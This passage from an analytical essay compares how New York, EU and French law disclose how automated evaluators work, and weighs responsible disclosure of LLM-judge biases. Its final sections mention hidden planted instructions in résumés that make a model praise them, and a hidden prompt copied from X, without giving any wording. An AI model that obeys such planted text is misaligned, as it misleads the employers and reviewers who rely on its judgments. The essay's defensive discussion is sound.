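| New York City's Local Law 144 | The public sees selection rates by sex and race. Candidates learn that a tool is in use and what it assesses. | Hardly | In force, poorly enforced |
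| EU platform-to-business regulation | Sellers and website owners learn the main ranking factors. | Yes, if they can change those factors | In force, under revision |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Employers and other users of a system learn its accuracy and limits. | Possibly | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU data protection law | A person learns how her data led to an automated decision. | Yes, if she can try again | In force |
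| France's 2019 justice reform | Nobody may analyse the decision patterns of named judges. | Not legally | In force |

### New York: selection rates by group

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. Under the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

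The audit compares groups by their impact ratios:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 200 of the men and 105 of the women.

| Group | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 35% | 0.70 |

Women are selected 0.70 times as often as men. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The auditor also has to calculate ratios for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool produces scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

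An auditor can use these figures to decide which tools need a closer look, or to check whether a tool has improved since last year. An applicant who reads that women have a ratio of 0.70 learns nothing about how to write her résumé. She might apply to an employer with a better ratio, a mild form of forum shopping, but the difference between the two employers could come from their applicants rather than their tools.

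An impact ratio can also miss the biases that strategic users exploit. If a screener favours résumés written by the model it runs on, and men and women of every ethnicity are equally likely to use that model, every ratio could be 1.00 and the tool would pass its audit.

The notice to candidates is slightly more useful to a strategic applicant, because it must state which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Most of these probably appear in the job advertisement already. The law does not require the notice to name the language model, though knowing the model could be more useful to her.

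### Few employers post an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Many of the others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that weigh heavily in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, considers itself exempt or uses no such tool.

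The city has had the same difficulty. New York State's Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors found 17 potential breaches among 32 companies, where DCWP had found one. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), DCWP struggled most with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Because the law relies on employers to identify themselves, they can evade it most easily by disclosing nothing.

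DCWP has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Illinois takes a different approach under amendments to its Human Rights Act, which since January 2026 have required employers to give notice when they use AI and forbidden them to use it in a discriminatory way (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The experiments with people who thought an AI was assessing them showed that even a bare notice can change behaviour.

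### How the EU's platform rule draws the line

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2019) deals with the danger of gaming more directly. It protects businesses that depend on online marketplaces, app stores and search engines to reach consumers. It may cover a person who lets her flat through a booking site, but not a job applicant.

Article 5 divides information about rankings into three parts:

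- A platform must disclose the main parameters that determine its ranking and explain their relative importance. It must also explain whether businesses can pay to rank higher, and what effect payment has.
- It may always keep its algorithms secret.
- It may withhold any other information that would, "with reasonable certainty", enable someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

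Suppose a booking site ranks flats mainly by guest ratings, price and the number of photographs. It must tell hosts that it uses these three factors and which matter most, but it can withhold the exact formula. It can also withhold how many suspicious reviews trigger an investigation, since a dishonest host could use that number to plant fake reviews and mislead guests.

The third part of Article 5 applies only if manipulation is more than a mere possibility and the harm would fall on consumers. A host who adds ten honest photographs to outrank a rival does not harm guests. The preamble encourages this sort of adaptation, since the description is meant to help businesses improve how they present their goods and services. The preamble also rules out commercial interests as a reason for refusing to disclose the main parameters.

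The compromise assumes that a general description is safe to publish and that the risk comes from publishing details. That is reasonable for guest ratings, which a host can't easily raise without pleasing guests, but less so for the biases of language models. If a site used a model that favoured long descriptions, a host would need to know only that longer is better. In Nairobi, people who had not seen the rule tended to change their phone use in the wrong direction, so knowing the right direction can be valuable even without the details.

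It is also unclear whether a platform would have to disclose such a bias. The preamble defines parameters broadly enough to include presentational features that have little to do with the product, and under the preamble, platforms should base their descriptions on actual data. A platform that had measured a strong preference for length in its model would therefore probably have to disclose it. This gives platforms a reason not to test their models, because without a test they would have nothing to report.

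Article 5 still applies, but its future is unsettled. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that repeal would cause problems for the Digital Markets Act, which borrows some of the regulation's definitions. In April 2026, a compromise in the Council, which represents the member states, kept Article 5 with no end date, as set out in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026). In June, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026) added a review every three years.

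The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, notes that talks can't start until Parliament has its own. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027.

### The AI Act: more for the employer than for the applicant

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes the provider of a system, such as a company that sells screening software, from the deployer, such as an employer that uses it. The Act classifies many systems for hiring, grading students, assessing creditworthiness and resolving disputes as high-risk.

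Under Article 13, providers of high-risk systems must give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system works for particular groups of people. A provider that knew its screener gave extra credit for length would probably have to tell employers, who could then correct for it.

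The people being judged are entitled to much less information. A deployer must tell them when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them. If the decision seriously harms their interests, Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

This division would protect evaluators from gaming if the instructions stayed with deployers. But the Act as adopted in 2024 also requires providers to register most high-risk systems in a public EU database and upload the instructions there, with exceptions for areas such as policing and migration. An applicant who knew which product an employer used could then look up its documented weaknesses. Providers may respond by describing those weaknesses vaguely, which would also make the instructions less useful to employers.

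The European Parliament announced in June that it had approved changes to the AI Act (*AI Act*, 2026), and the postponed deadlines have been in force since July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and education now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, on 2 August 2028. Until the hiring duties start, an employer mostly depends on what its supplier chooses to disclose.

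### A right to know what would have changed the result

EU data protection law already gives some people a right to an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the check, cited trade secrecy to avoid explaining it fully.

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that a customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

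A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The Court's suggestion would suit a strategic user, because an explanation of what would have changed the result is like the sliders that let people in Nairobi see what each change in their behaviour would earn. How much the explanation helps depends on the data. A borrower who learns that two late payments caused the refusal can become a better risk, but finding out that 100 more words would have got a job applicant an interview only tells her about a bias in the model.

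Each explanation covers one case and comes after the decision, so it is less useful to someone who can apply only once. But a coaching company could collect hundreds of explanations from applicants and work out much of the rule. The right to an explanation also applies only to fully automated decisions, so an employer may avoid it by having a recruiter genuinely review the results.

### France: no statistics on named judges

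France, by contrast, restricts the analysis of individual human judges. Article 33 of its March 2019 justice reform opened court decisions to the public but banned reusing the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders risk up to five years in prison. The ban covers named individuals, so researchers can still compare whole courts.

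The Constitutional Council upheld the ban that month. It explained that the legislature wanted to prevent profiling that could put pressure on judges or lead people to choose a court strategically, a practice known as forum shopping.

Critics object that the ban also stops people from finding out whether judges treat similar cases the same way. In 2016 the lawyer Michaël Benesty published statistics suggesting that some French judges rejected appeals against deportation far more often than others. *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Langford and Madsen, 2019) argues that the law threatens research and public scrutiny of the courts. A person facing deportation usually can't choose her judge, so such figures give her little strategic advantage, but she may need them to show that the outcome depended on which judge heard her case.

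The ban doesn't remove private knowledge either. A large law firm that appears before the same judges every month learns their habits without compiling statistics, while someone with one case in her life doesn't get that chance. Assigning judges at random would prevent most forum shopping without hiding how they differ.

A similar ban on profiling language models would be harder to justify. A model has no career to threaten, so the concern about pressure on judges doesn't apply. Forum shopping is still a concern, but a company could get around the ban by running its old disputes through several models in private. The ban would mainly silence researchers and consumer groups who publish their findings.

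### What laboratories publish about their own models

Most of what the public knows about the biases of language models was published without any law prompting it. Some of it comes from system cards, which laboratories publish with new models to describe their abilities, risks and test results. OpenAI and Anthropic have both included results on BBQ, a test with questions about people from different social groups, in their system cards. Some of the questions can't be answered from the text provided, and a model shows bias if it answers them by picking the person who fits a stereotype.

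Like impact ratios, such results are valuable to an auditor but of little use for gaming a model. Outside researchers have published most of the findings on biases that applicants can exploit, such as preferences for length or formatting. One exception is Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which reported a test of whether models favour themselves when making decisions.

Laboratories could fill this gap by measuring the same biases in every new version and publishing the results on the day of release, so the lists would no longer describe last year's model. But a laboratory chooses which tests to report, and it can't know what instructions an employer will add.

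Outside researchers who discuss the risk of gaming give different reasons for publishing. *Context Over Content* treats withholding findings as more dangerous than publishing them, while Pagan and colleagues rely on models changing too quickly for the findings to help cheats. But such rapid change would also limit how long the findings are useful to employers.

Others publish only part of what they know. AAAI's AI reviewer team described the purpose of each prompt but withheld the wording. Article 5 draws a similar line. This approach probably works better for AI review than for a simple bias, because an author who knows that a reviewer checks for technical errors can do little with that knowledge except correct them.

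### Telling the developer first

Security researchers' standard practice is to report a dangerous software flaw privately to the company responsible, give the company time to release a fix and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. If the company fixes the flaw in time, the team usually waits another 30 days to publish the details so that users can install the fix. If the deadline passes without a fix, the team publishes anyway, which stops companies from burying the report.

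Withholding the exact wording suits planted instructions fairly well. A hidden sentence that makes a model praise a résumé does no harm until someone uses it, and honest applicants lose nothing by not knowing the wording. The employer can start removing hidden text from files long before the developer has trained a more resistant model. If the wording is public, people can copy it, as some scientists did with a hidden prompt posted on X.

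A preference for length is different, because it leads a model to misjudge people even if nobody exploits it. While the preference stays secret, naturally brief writers lose marks without knowing why. Waiting for a fix may also be futile, because the newest LLM judges are on average no less biased than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A 90-day deadline would have expired many times since then.

Schools and employers could act sooner than developers, for example by correcting scores for length. But a researcher doesn't know who uses a model to judge people, and a warning sent to thousands of schools would not stay private. Once it leaked, pupils with well-informed parents or tutors would hear about the bias first. Secrecy also does little to stop a company that can find the bias by running its own tests on the model.

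Whether a delay reduces errors also depends on how the evaluator uses the scores. In the college example, mistakes doubled when only the applicants learned of the hidden bonus for long essays. A delay that gave the college time to correct the scores would have prevented the extra mistakes. But if an employer ranks candidates and all of them can pad equally easily, publishing the bias can correct the ranking before anyone fixes the model. This happened when Ana was ranked against Ben, who is naturally long-winded.

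A short delay therefore makes most sense for a bias in a test with a pass mark, provided the examiners can correct it before the next sitting. If they can't, the researcher could still publish the type of bias and its approximate size but withhold any program that automatically tailors submissions to it. Honest writers would then learn enough to avoid losing marks, while cheats would have to do some of the tailoring themselves.
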